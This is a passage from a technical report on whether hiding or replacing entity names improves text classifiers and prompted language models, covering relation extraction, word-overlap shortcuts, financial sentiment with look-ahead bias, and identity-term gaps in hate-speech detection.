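Each score is the median micro F1 of five runs, on the 100-point scale:

| Input | CNN | BERT | MTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 54.7 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Type labels in place of names | 59.1 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| **Gain from hiding names** | **+4.4** | **+0.3** | **+0.5** |
| Names and types both hidden | 44.1 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Names only | 43.4 | 46.6 | 43.3 |
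| Types only | 29.5 | 27.7 | 30.4 |

The CNN gained 4.4 points without the names, while the two pretrained models hardly changed. Peng and colleagues think the CNN overfitted the names because it couldn't make full use of the context. The test set is large enough that the choice of test sentences is unlikely to explain the CNN's gain.

The type labels complicate the comparison slightly. The CNN's input already included a tag for the type of each named entity, so the labels probably added little information. BERT had to infer the types from the names. BERT's small gain may therefore reflect both the benefit of clearer types and the loss of other useful information in the names.

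When a neutral placeholder hid the types too, all three models lost between 10.6 and 11.3 points compared with the full text. Peng and colleagues conclude that the most useful information in a name is its type. Whether hiding names helps or harms the CNN therefore depends on the placeholder.

The names were also no less predictive for the stronger models, so the data still contained a shortcut. BERT scored 46.6 from the names alone, the highest of the three models and three points more than the CNN. Some of this score comes from the types that the names reveal, but BERT scored 18.9 points more with names alone than with types alone.

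### What BERT's errors reveal

Of the sentences that BERT labelled correctly with the full text, 95.7% were also correct with type labels. Of its errors with the full text, only 68.1% stayed the same. Some of these differences would arise between any two training runs.

Two errors illustrate how names may have misled BERT. Given a sentence stating that a woman was born in Washington state, BERT predicted that she lived there. In the training data, "Washington" had appeared only with the relation "state of residence". Given a sentence reporting that Bank of America had acquired Countrywide Financial, BERT predicted no relation between the companies. "Bank of America Corp." had appeared in training only in examples labelled "no relation". BERT made neither mistake when type labels replaced the names. Peng and colleagues say that the training pattern "may cause" such errors. Swapping the names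 in these sentences would test whether it did.

The type labels also caused errors. One sentence referred to a boy as both "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw". When the same label replaced both names, BERT no longer identified them as two names for one person.

Peng and colleagues also examined errors that appeared only when both names and types were hidden. In 42% of the sampled cases, the sentence still stated the relation clearly. They suggest that the full-text model had relied on superficial cues in the names to get these right. But the names had also revealed the types, so we can't tell from this figure how much the model relied on memorised names and how much on legitimate type information.

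Pretraining was much less of a safeguard when BERT had few labelled examples:

| Training sentences | Full text | Names and types hidden | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 703 | 21.1 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| 6,833 | 57.9 | 44.6 | 43.3 |
| 68,124 | 68.3 | 57.0 | 46.6 |

With 703 sentences, BERT did no better with the whole sentence than with the two names. Neither did MTB, which scored 30.4 with the full text and 30.8 with the names alone. Peng and colleagues designed a further pretraining method that taught the model to group sentences by the relation they express. A model trained this way scored 48.5 with the full text and 35.0 with the names alone. The emotion headlines provided about 4,000 training texts, so a result from a model fine-tuned on much more data may not apply to them.

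### Reliance after the gain has gone

BERT's gain was only 0.3, but swap tests indicate that it still relied on particular names. In *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) replaced names in the TACRED test set with others of the same type, and BERT's micro F1 fell from 67.5 to 57.8. The swaps rarely changed the correct label. In a manual check of 200 altered sentences, including some with other kinds of replacement, only two had the wrong label.

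Memorised names may not explain all of the 9.7-point fall. When Li and colleagues instead replaced the words between the two names with similar words, the score fell to 60.4, so BERT was sensitive to rewording in general. Their BERT also differed slightly from Peng and colleagues' model, although the two had similar scores on the original sentences. Still, hiding names can bring almost no gain even when changing them causes a large drop.

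LUKE and IRE, the stronger models in the earlier swap tests, showed the same weakness in a more controlled experiment. In *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, He, Chu and colleagues (2025) drew replacement names of the same type from Wikidata, a public database. They used a names-only classifier to select replacements with little bias and a language model to pick the most natural-sounding sentence.

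| Model and dataset | Original names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| LUKE, TACRED | 70.8 | 44.4 |
| IRE, TACRED | 71.3 | 50.9 |
| LUKE, Re-TACRED | 88.9 | 39.4 |
| IRE, Re-TACRED | 87.4 | 46.3 |

These drops aren't directly comparable with BERT's, because He and colleagues selected the replacements for low bias and Li and colleagues didn't, so LUKE may not rely on names more than BERT does.

He and colleagues have good evidence that the new sentences had not become too hard. They trained another version of IRE with a penalty for changing its predictions when the names changed, along with a smaller adjustment for biased examples. It scored 72.0 on the original TACRED sentences and 70.0 on those with new names. The altered sentences therefore contained nearly all the information IRE needed, and the large drop came from how the ordinary model had learned to use it.

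### Why pretraining can help

Pretraining reduces some shortcuts, and *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) offers a convincing explanation. It studies models' tendency to treat two sentences that share many words as agreeing in meaning.

For natural language inference, they trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs built to expose this shortcut. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but doesn't imply it. For paraphrase recognition, they trained on QQP, a collection of question pairs from Quora, and tested on PAWS. One PAWS pair consists of "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

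These are average accuracies over five runs:

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

The networks in the first two rows differ only in pretraining, which raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points. Larger models with more pretraining text did better still.

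Tu and colleagues found that whether a pretrained model ignored the shortcut depended a great deal on the fine-tuning data. This is evidence against the possibility that pretraining alone teaches a model enough about language to do so. In 727 of MultiNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis. These pairs contradict the shortcut, and many others contradict it to a lesser degree.

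To test whether the models had learned from such exceptions, Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models were close to random guessing on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop, so it came from the missing exceptions, not the smaller training set.

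A shortcut normally makes exceptions hard to learn from. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a standard classifier first uses the shortcut to fit most examples. Once the error on these levels off, there is little pressure to learn better features, and the classifier overfits the few remaining examples. BERT, however, apparently learned something more general from the exceptions. Its accuracy on held-out exceptions in MultiNLI kept rising until about the tenth pass through the training data, while its overall accuracy stopped improving after about five.

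This affects comparisons between models, because a pretrained model may look more dependent on a shortcut if training stops as soon as ordinary accuracy levels off than it would after longer training. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base for longer and got 62.5% on HANS, compared with the 53.8% that earlier researchers had reported.

In the Marlow example, ten of her 50 headlines aren't angry, and a pretrained model might learn from those that the wording matters more than her name. If another person appears in only three headlines, all of them angry, the model has no exceptions for that name to learn from, although it may learn from other people's headlines that names are unreliable. The experiments on word overlap don't show whether this lesson transfers from one name to another.

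### When the stronger model does no better

Pretraining did not clearly help on PAWS. BERT-base scored 4.5 points lower with pretraining than without it, and every model did worse than random guessing. The test set has only 677 pairs, so small differences in this column mean little.

Tu and colleagues attribute the poor results to exceptions being scarce and difficult. Only 247 of QQP's 364,000 training pairs have exactly the same words but different meanings. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS. When the researchers trained directly on nearly 12,000 examples from each test collection, all models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS.

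They then trained BERT-base on several related datasets at once, which raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. To find out where the improvement came from, they removed 228 exceptions from QQP, fewer than one in a thousand of its pairs. Accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs instead. The extra data had mainly helped BERT learn from the few exceptions in QQP.

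Other comparisons are also mixed. Ravuru and Srivastava found that RoBERTa seemed not to use some inference cues that BERT used, but both models used all ten cues in the toxicity data. In the PolitiFact experiment by Hansen and colleagues, BERT gained much more from hiding the claim than the two simpler models did.

### Fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters

The models in the 2020 studies are small by current standards. BERT-base has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas developers now fine-tune language models with billions. Later work has weakened the argument that a large enough model will stop relying on shortcuts.

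Fine-tuning can give a shortcut to a model that had none. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters that already recognised the sentiment of film reviews with about 88% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on a set of reviews where a fixed marker preceded every negative review and no positive one. In the test set, half of the negative reviews and half of the positive ones had the marker.

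Accuracy fell to about 51%. It was 83 percentage points higher on reviews where the marker agreed with the sentiment than on those where it didn't, which implies accuracies of just over 90% and just under 10%. Before fine-tuning, this difference had been close to zero.

The reviews still expressed their sentiment, which the model could already recognise, so Sun and Troitskii go too far in calling the marker the only signal that fine-tuning could learn. The model just did not need to keep using the wording to fit the training data, which contained no exceptions to the link between marker and label. The result therefore fits the explanation by Tu and colleagues well, but it is an extreme case, since real names rarely predict a label perfectly.

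The same study also fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested all three models on four ordinary datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments. On every dataset, the accuracy of all three models, including the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, differed between examples that fitted a known shortcut and examples that contradicted it. Sun and Troitskii reduced this difference by 23% to 68% by discarding part of the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, which lowered accuracy by less than two points.

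These larger models can also score well on ordinary test data while still using the word-overlap shortcut. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) lists a version of LLaMA 3.1 8B that scored about 92% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it got 98.9% of the entailment pairs right but only 42.3% of the others, or 70.6% overall. RoBERTa-large had reached 77.1% on HANS six years earlier, with a lower MultiNLI score. The two experiments differ in more than the model, so they don't show that LLaMA is worse, but its size clearly didn't remove the problem.

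For even larger models, the evidence comes mostly from text generation. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three learned accidental patterns from these examples. For instance, they tended to leave out the usual introductory sentence before the code when a request contained "Write a Python function". The smallest model overfitted most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

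In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading patterns in 10% or 90% of the training examples for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic, following instructions and answering questions about documents. Accuracy often fell when the pattern was more common, but in some settings it stayed the same or rose. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive.

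The dataset can matter more than the model's size. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from inference pairs and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy a model kept:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy without nouns} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy with full text} - \text{chance}}$$

A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% on MultiNLI, meaning its accuracy fell from 87.8% to about 73%. On ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, a larger RoBERTa kept only 24%. The researchers also prompted two sizes of the language model OLMo 3 without fine-tuning, the larger with more than four times as many parameters. These models kept 68% and 70% on MultiNLI but 14% and 19% on ANLI. Some of the remaining words are legitimate evidence, so *R* doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts directly. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute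 much of the difference to cues such as negation in MultiNLI's hypotheses.

Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" because the student is cheaper to run. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, report that students fall further behind their teachers under distribution shift than on ordinary test data. They argue that a student can learn misleading associations from the training examples and can also copy errors that a shortcut caused in the teacher. A developer planning to deploy the student therefore has to run the swap test on the student itself.

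## Whether prompted large language models judge better without names

A developer who prompts a language model for labels doesn't train it on labelled examples. Any association with Marlow's name that makes the model mislabel headlines about her must therefore come from its general pretraining text or the developer's later tuning, not from the headlines the investigator collected. Counting how often her name appears with anger in those headlines can't show what the model learned. The model may link her name to anger because of ten years of news coverage, or it may not link her name to anything.

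Prompting also changes the hiding test, because without a training stage the investigator can hide the span only at test time. The result therefore includes any odd effect the placeholder has on the model. However, the investigator doesn't need to average over training runs and can use every labelled text for testing.

A model pretrained on text up to 2024 has probably also read about the consequences of a headline from 2019. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where this is a serious problem because researchers test trading strategies by simulating them on old news.

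### Knowing the future and knowing the company

In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) distinguish two ways a company's name can affect how a model classifies news. Their example is the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which is neither good nor bad for the share price. A model that has learned that those earnings disappointed investors may classify the headline as bad news. This is look-ahead bias, the use of specific knowledge about what happened right after the text appeared. A model that has learned only that Google generally did well in 2019 may classify it as good news. Glasserman and Lin call this the distraction effect, in which general knowledge of a company affects how the model classifies a text about it.

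Look-ahead bias should make a simulated strategy look better than it could have been in practice, and it can't occur with news published after the model's training data ends. Distraction can raise or lower performance and can affect both old and new headlines.

Glasserman and Lin define distraction broadly, as every difference between the answers with and without the name that look-ahead bias doesn't explain. That includes any effect of their placeholder, "Blahblahblah". They got similar results with other random strings, so an effect specific to that word is less likely, but all the replacements were nonsense, and nonsense names in general could still affect the answers.

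### GPT-3.5 and the hidden companies

The researchers gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, two collections of headlines. One contained 129,431 headlines from the web about 6,723 companies, and the other contained 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about 678 large companies. The prompt asked whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term, with "unknown" as a third option. A simulated strategy then bought shares in companies with good news, bet against those with bad news, and held each position for about a day. They ran the strategy once with the original headlines and once with company and product names replaced.

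These are the mean daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The intervals follow from the published *t*-statistics.

| Headlines | Period | Names visible | Names hidden | Gain from hiding | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | In training period | 25.08 | 30.97 | +5.89 | −0.4 to 12.2 | 0.066 |
| Reuters | In training period | 10.74 | 13.84 | +3.10 | 0.5 to 5.7 | 0.017 |
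| Web | After it | 16.32 | 11.09 | −5.23 | −13.8 to 3.3 | 0.23 |
| Reuters | After it | 6.07 | 12.23 | +6.16 | −0.3 to 12.7 | 0.064 |

(The text of the September 2023 preprint gives the second gain as 4.37, but that figure is the difference between two standard deviations. The means differ by 3.10.)

Hiding the names should have lowered returns in the training period by removing look-ahead bias. Returns rose instead, so Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction had lowered returns more than look-ahead bias had raised them.

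Some of the effect attributed to distraction may also come from knowledge of the future, but over a longer period than the trade. One headline reported that Facebook would not extend European privacy law to the rest of the world. GPT-3.5 classified it as good news when the name was visible and as bad news when the name was hidden. The shares fell 0.6% in the next trading period but rose 25% over the quarter. If the good-news label came from training data that reflected the quarterly gain, trading on it for one day would have lost money.

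Glasserman and Lin suggest that most of the distraction came from such knowledge, because the advantage of hiding names was no longer statistically significant after the training period. The web headlines support this, since the gain from hiding names became a loss, but the Reuters headlines don't. Their gain doubled, and it lost significance only because the later period had 314 trading days instead of about 1,700.

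### Better by which measure?

The higher returns did not come from more correct answers. Glasserman and Lin also checked whether each verdict matched the direction in which the share price moved. For the training period, their figures add up as follows:

| | Web, visible | Web, hidden | Reuters, visible | Reuters, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 19.4% | 16.4% | 17.1% | 12.8% |
| Neutral | 63.0% | 44.7% | 66.8% | 74.4% |
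| Wrong | 17.6% | 39.0% | 16.2% | 12.9% |

Hiding the names lowered the share of right answers on both sources. On the web headlines, the share of wrong answers rose from 17.60% to 38.95%, yet the strategy earned more. Someone who judged the experiment by accuracy would have concluded that GPT-3.5 does better with the names.

Glasserman and Lin attribute the web result to overconfidence. The average loss was 242 basis points when the version with the name was wrong and the version without it was neutral, and 97 when the version without the name was wrong and the one with it was neutral. But the first case covers 1.70% of the headlines and the second 20.48%, so total losses are almost five times as large in the second. Overconfidence therefore can't account for the higher returns on this source. They may instead come from how the strategy combines headlines into daily portfolios, where each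 headline counts for more on days with fewer headlines.

The figure of 38.95% may be too high. In 2.59% of cases, Glasserman and Lin count the answer with the name as right and the answer without it as wrong. If these were opposite bets on the same shares, one would lose what the other gained. But the average gain is 278 basis points and the average loss is 4, so many of the answers counted as wrong were probably neutral.

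The Reuters figures have less of this problem and show the effect of a name more clearly. In about 10% of the headlines, GPT-3.5 was neutral without the name and gave a verdict with it. Those extra verdicts were right in 5.17% of all headlines and wrong in 4.99%, which is little better than chance.

Company size partly supports this reading. Among the web headlines from the training period, the average market value was $35 billion for companies GPT-3.5 recommended buying, $42 billion for those it recommended betting against, and $18 billion for the rest. Similar gaps appeared after the training period. Glasserman and Lin infer that the model is more likely to make a recommendation about companies it learned more about in training. But the gap could also arise because news about large companies is more dramatic. Checking whether the gap shrinks when the names are hidden would distinguish the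 two explanations.

### When full text predicts better

Wu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with newer models. They used 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results with investors. The calls took place between November 2023 and December 2024. The models' training data ended in October 2023, so the models could not have memorised what happened next. The researchers asked the models for the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within twelve months, once from the full transcript and once from an anonymised one.

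The table shows how many percentage points the actual rate of downgrades rose when a model's score rose by one standard deviation. A larger number means a more informative score.

| Model | Full text | Anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| o3-mini | 7.0 | 4.6 |

All three models did better with the full text, and the difference was largest for o3-mini, the only one designed to reason at length before answering. When Wu and colleagues put both scores into one regression, the anonymised score added nothing detectable for GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o, whose two scores had coefficients of 3.9 and 2.5.

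Anonymisation here removed much more than names. A program replaced every company, person, place, date and number it recognised, which came to 19% of the text. A second method used a language model to mask these details and, where necessary, rephrase the rest until the company was hard to identify. GPT-4o-mini could still name the company from context in 67% of the transcripts anonymised by the first method, but in only 9% of those anonymised by the second. Both methods reduced predictive power by about the same amount, so being able to guess the company apparently helped the model little when it scored the text.

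To find out which details mattered, the researchers left one kind visible at a time and hid the others. These are GPT-4o-mini's results on the same scale:

| Details left visible | Rise in downgrades |
|---|---|
| All | 6.1 |
| Numbers and dates | 5.8 |
| Companies, people and other groups | 5.8 |
| Products, events and similar | 5.1 |
| Places | 4.9 |
| None | 4.7 |

Showing either the numbers or the names recovered most of the loss, so each can partly substitute for the other. In the second row, with the numbers visible and everything else hidden, the loss was just 0.3 points. Hiding only the names would probably cause no greater loss.

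### Lost evidence and changed readings

Hiding a detail can remove evidence or change the meaning of the evidence that remains, as in the earlier example of the company that lays off 10,000 people.

Wu and colleagues tried to measure the two effects separately. They asked GPT-4o-mini to score each transcript on ten factors that S&P uses, such as liquidity and competitive position, and to quote the passage that best supported each score. If the model quoted a different passage after anonymisation, or none, they counted this as displaced evidence. If it quoted the same passage but gave a different score, they counted it as a changed reading.

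Only 34% of the passages the model had quoted about competitive position stayed the same under the first method. Scores also tended to rise, which means the model's assessments became more pessimistic. For liquidity and three other financial factors, scores rose by an average of three to four percentage points under that method.

The researchers then calculated how well the combined scores predicted downgrades with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. The effect of one change depends on whether the other has already happened, so they averaged over the two possible orders. With *R*² as the share of variation explained, adjusted for the number of variables, the contribution of changed readings is

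$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{reread}}\right) + \left(R^2_{\text{replaced}} - R^2_{\text{both}}\right)\right]$$

where "reread" means that only the readings changed and "replaced" that only the evidence did. Changed readings accounted for about 59% of the loss under either method, and displaced evidence for the other 41%. The total loss was small, however, with *R*² falling from about 0.226 to 0.218. Dividing up a difference of 0.008 is unlikely to give precise shares, so the safest conclusion is that both effects contributed.

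Researchers who don't know the outcomes can still estimate how much anonymisation disturbed a particular text. Let *R* be the score for the full text and *A* the score for the anonymised text, each expressed in standard deviations from its mean, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Wu and colleagues define the anonymisation gap as

$$\text{gap} = \left|\frac{A}{\rho} - R\right|$$

Dividing the anonymised score by ρ corrects for the general weakening that anonymising causes. With a correlation of ρ = 0.9, a text that scores 1.0 in full and 0.9 anonymised has a gap of zero. If its anonymised score is 0 instead, the gap is 1. Under the paper's assumptions, a gap of *g* divides the predictive strength of the anonymised score by 1 + *g*², so a gap of 1 halves it. In the data, increasing the gap by one standard deviation reduced that predictive strength by 37% for the first method and 24%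 for the second.

A large gap between the two scores does not mean that the full text gave the better one. If the text dates from the training period, the full-text score may reflect the model's memory of the outcome, and the gap could also come from a bias that anonymisation removed. The measure is easiest to interpret for recent texts.

### Why the two studies disagree

The type of text seems to explain much of the disagreement. When Wu and colleagues repeated their analysis on 52,716 news headlines from after the cutoff, anonymisation hardly mattered, even though it hid 38% of the words. A rise of one standard deviation in the sentiment score went with a return of 43.9 basis points for the full headlines and 43.2 for the anonymised ones. When both scores were included in the same regression, the coefficient was 31.4 for the full headlines and 13.1 for the anonymised ones. Both were statistically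 significant, so the anonymised score still added a little information.

Glasserman and Lin also found no clear difference on headlines from after the training period. Their significant result came from older headlines, where GPT-3.5's knowledge of later events could interfere with its judgments. So neither study gives strong evidence that hiding company names helps or hurts performance much on recent headlines.

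The studies also measured different returns. Wu and colleagues used the return around the time of the news, which measures how well a score captures the market's reaction. Glasserman and Lin used the return from a trade made after the news, which depends on the market reacting slowly. The texts differed too. An earnings call runs to about 9,500 tokens and is full of figures, so anonymising it removes far more evidence than replacing one name in a headline.

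Whether background knowledge about a company is a shortcut or legitimate evidence depends most on the question in the prompt. Whether a headline is good news should depend mainly on what the headline reports, so a general belief that Google is a strong company can easily mislead. But background knowledge is legitimate evidence when the question is whether S&P will downgrade a company, because the answer depends on the company's condition.

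A test can at least separate the effect of names from that of other telltale details by masking each on its own. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), which uses a language model to score analysts' reports on companies, compares four versions of each report: nothing masked, only the company masked, only the information about the analyst's target price masked, and both masked.

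### Separating memory from reputation

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, prompted models with a company name and a date but no news, using the form "After [date], [company] stock went", and compared the probabilities of "up" and "down". This is the prompted equivalent of a names-only baseline. If a model is equally confident whatever the date, it probably has a fixed bias for or against the company, which they call a brand prior. A model whose confidence varies with the date may have memorized what happened on particular dates.

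They measure confidence by entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and 1 for a fifty-fifty guess:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This measure can misclassify memory as a brand prior. A model that gives "up" a probability of 90% for one quarter and 10% for the next has an entropy of 0.47 both times. The measure would therefore classify it as having a brand prior, although one would expect memory to produce such a confident change of direction. Comparing the probabilities themselves would avoid this mistake.

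Li, Wang and Ma treat a brand prior as legitimate reasoning that a correction should leave alone, whereas Glasserman and Lin would count it as a distraction. Relying on a general view of the company is easier to defend in Li, Wang and Ma's task, because the model used a summary of past prices to decide whether to trade and had no news to misread.

One of their experiments tested hiding names directly by having 11 small language models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, trade a fund that tracks the US stock market. The researchers compared the models' ranking on data from 2010 to 2020, which the models might remember, with their ranking in 2025, after all of their training had ended. The rank correlation, averaged over all groups of seven models, was 0.779 with the names visible and 0.547 with placeholders. A stronger instruction to ignore later events lowered the correlation to 0.482. Only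 the researchers' own method, which subtracts the model's apparent memory from its output, raised it, to 0.846.

Hiding the names therefore made the old data a worse guide to later performance. It also didn't consistently remove an advantage on the old data, where the Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's return with its risk, rose for seven of the 11 models and fell for four. Li and colleagues point out that the experiment ran each condition only once, so some of these changes may be noise. It also used only one fund, whose identity a model could perhaps infer from the prices.

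### Identity terms in hate speech

Stock returns are an indirect test of classification, because a model can classify a headline correctly and still lose money. Tests with labelled text avoid this problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four prompted models in September 2026 with HateCheck, a collection of short test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. They used 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful. Each template had seven versions that differed only in the identity term (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants) and had the same correct label.

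The models were highly accurate overall. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences.) The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often a model missed hateful statements about women than the same statements about the other groups. The first of these columns is for the ordinary prompt, and the second is for the same prompt with HateCheck's definition of hate speech added.

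| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates with mixed verdicts | Extra misses for women | With definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 10.5% | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 6.2% | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 2.2% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.9% | No clear difference | – |

A template had mixed verdicts if any of its seven versions got a different answer, so these percentages are higher than the chance that a single swap changes the verdict. The gap between women and the other groups is more informative. Hy4 missed 9.8% of the hateful statements about women (32 of 325), compared with an average of about 1.5% for the other groups.

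The models' explanations suggest how this happened. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but classified correctly for another group. The explanations don't prove what caused the verdicts, since a model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its verdict, but the pattern is consistent enough to make this a good hypothesis to test.

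One could also argue that the models' answers are reasonable. "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, so a threat against "that woman" may have nothing to do with her sex, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the identity. HateCheck gives both the same label, but some human readers might not. The argument is weaker for "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed, because that sentence is clearly about the whole group.

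Adding the definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gap slightly, but the change was not statistically significant for either Hy4 or DeepSeek. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and adding it clearly increased Hy4's extra misses for immigrants, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. An instruction in the prompt can thus change how a model treats an identity term without correcting the difference it was meant to correct.

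GLM wrongly flagged 13 (10.4%) of the non-hateful sentences about Black people, and no more than 3.6% for any other group. Much of this difference came from the mix of test sentences. Eight of the 13 errors involved slurs that members of a group use about themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. When groups were compared on identical templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points.

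Wang and Song swapped the terms rather than removing them, so their results measure how much the models rely on the terms, not whether hiding them improves accuracy. All four models came from Chinese developers and are suited to labelling text in bulk, so the size of the gap may differ in other models. The gap varies a lot even among these four, whose overall accuracies are within 1.3 points of each other.

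### The missing emotion test

Nobody appears to have repeated the emotion-role test of Oberländer and colleagues with prompted models. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) has the closest design. It asks models including GPT-4, GPT-5, Mistral and LLaMA to name the emotions of people described in captions. It uses each caption as written, with the person's gender swapped, and with the gender removed, and keeps the annotators' original labels for all three versions. Removing the gender hides part of the input, but it leaves the person in the text and doesn't test associations with particular names.

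Two other studies vary the model's persona. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 recognised emotions less accurately when given the persona of someone from an underrepresented group. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) gives models personas of different nationalities and compares the emotions they attribute. Both studies concern the imagined reader of a text, whereas the emotion-role test concerns the person in it.

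The original test would now be fairly simple to repeat. A current model could be prompted with three kinds of input for each of the 3,458 headlines that have a labelled experiencer: the full headline, a version with a placeholder for the experiencer, and versions with several swapped names. Since this needs no training stage, every headline could be used for testing. If hiding the experiencer raised accuracy by three points and changed whether the answer was right in 21% of cases, as in the earlier example, McNemar's *z* would be about 3.9 instead of 1.46.

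The headlines date from 2019, and the labelled corpus has been public since 2020. A current model may therefore have been trained on the headlines, their labels and later news about the people in them. Repeating the test on headlines written after the model's training ended, and labelled in the same way, would show whether any gain from hiding names also holds for news the model has not seen.

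## Whether to hide, keep or replace the span

Even when hiding a span improves accuracy, it is often not the best choice. The span may include evidence the task needs, and Khani and Liang proved that removing even a spurious feature can increase error. A model may also rely on names even if hiding them doesn't improve accuracy, and may still need correcting before anyone uses it on next year's news. The decision therefore depends more on what the span contributes to the task than on how much accuracy improves.

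### What the task needs from the span

| What the span contributes | Sound choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the task needs | Hide it | A news agency's name in a headline classified by emotion |
| Only its type | Replace it with a type label | Two names in relation extraction, where a person can't be a company's subsidiary |
| The form of a name, but no particular identity | Swap in random names during training | Headlines for a model that handles placeholders badly |
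| Sometimes the identity itself | Keep it and correct the model | A company's name in a credit forecast |

If swap tests show no reliance on the span, there is nothing to correct, and it is best to leave the text as it is.

It may be best to replace only part of a span. In "widow Carol Dean", "widow" is a fair clue to sadness but the name is no clue to the emotion, so one would write "widow [person]". Oberländer and colleagues hid whole experiencer spans, which removed words like "widow" along with the names.

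### Type labels and random names

A type label preserves what Peng and colleagues found to be the most useful information in a name, and it can either replace the name or stand beside it. In *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, Zhou and Chen (2021) put the label beside the name for IRE, one of the models in the swap tests, and reached a micro F1 of 74.6. But the model can still read the name in this format, and IRE's score fell sharply when Wang and colleagues swapped the names, so only replacing the name removes the shortcut.

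Replacing the names in each headline with new random ones on every pass through the training data prevents any name from keeping a stable link to an emotion. All mentions of a person need the same replacement, and relatives should still share a surname. The test set needs varied names too, because a benchmark that repeats a few names can't show how a model handles unfamiliar ones.

Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, compared several treatments of names. These are micro F1 scores for LUKE on TACRED, averaged over three runs:

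| Treatment | Original names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| Names hidden | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Names substituted | 66.6 | 60.3 |
| Variational method | 70.4 | 66.5 |

Hiding and substitution lowered the score on both test sets, so neither was worth using here. But substitution can work well as part of a different training method, such as the penalty He and colleagues used to make IRE's predictions less sensitive to new names. Similarly, *DBR* (2025) masks suspected shortcut words during training and pushes the model's predictions for the masked and unmasked texts closer together.

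Replacing the names in a test set should not change a model's score if the names are hidden from it. Yet on BioRED, a biomedical dataset, LUKE's score with names hidden fell from 53.2 to 40.2 when the names were replaced. Either some names remained visible or the two test sets differed in other ways, so it is safer to compare the treatments within each column than across columns.

### Exchanging names between documents

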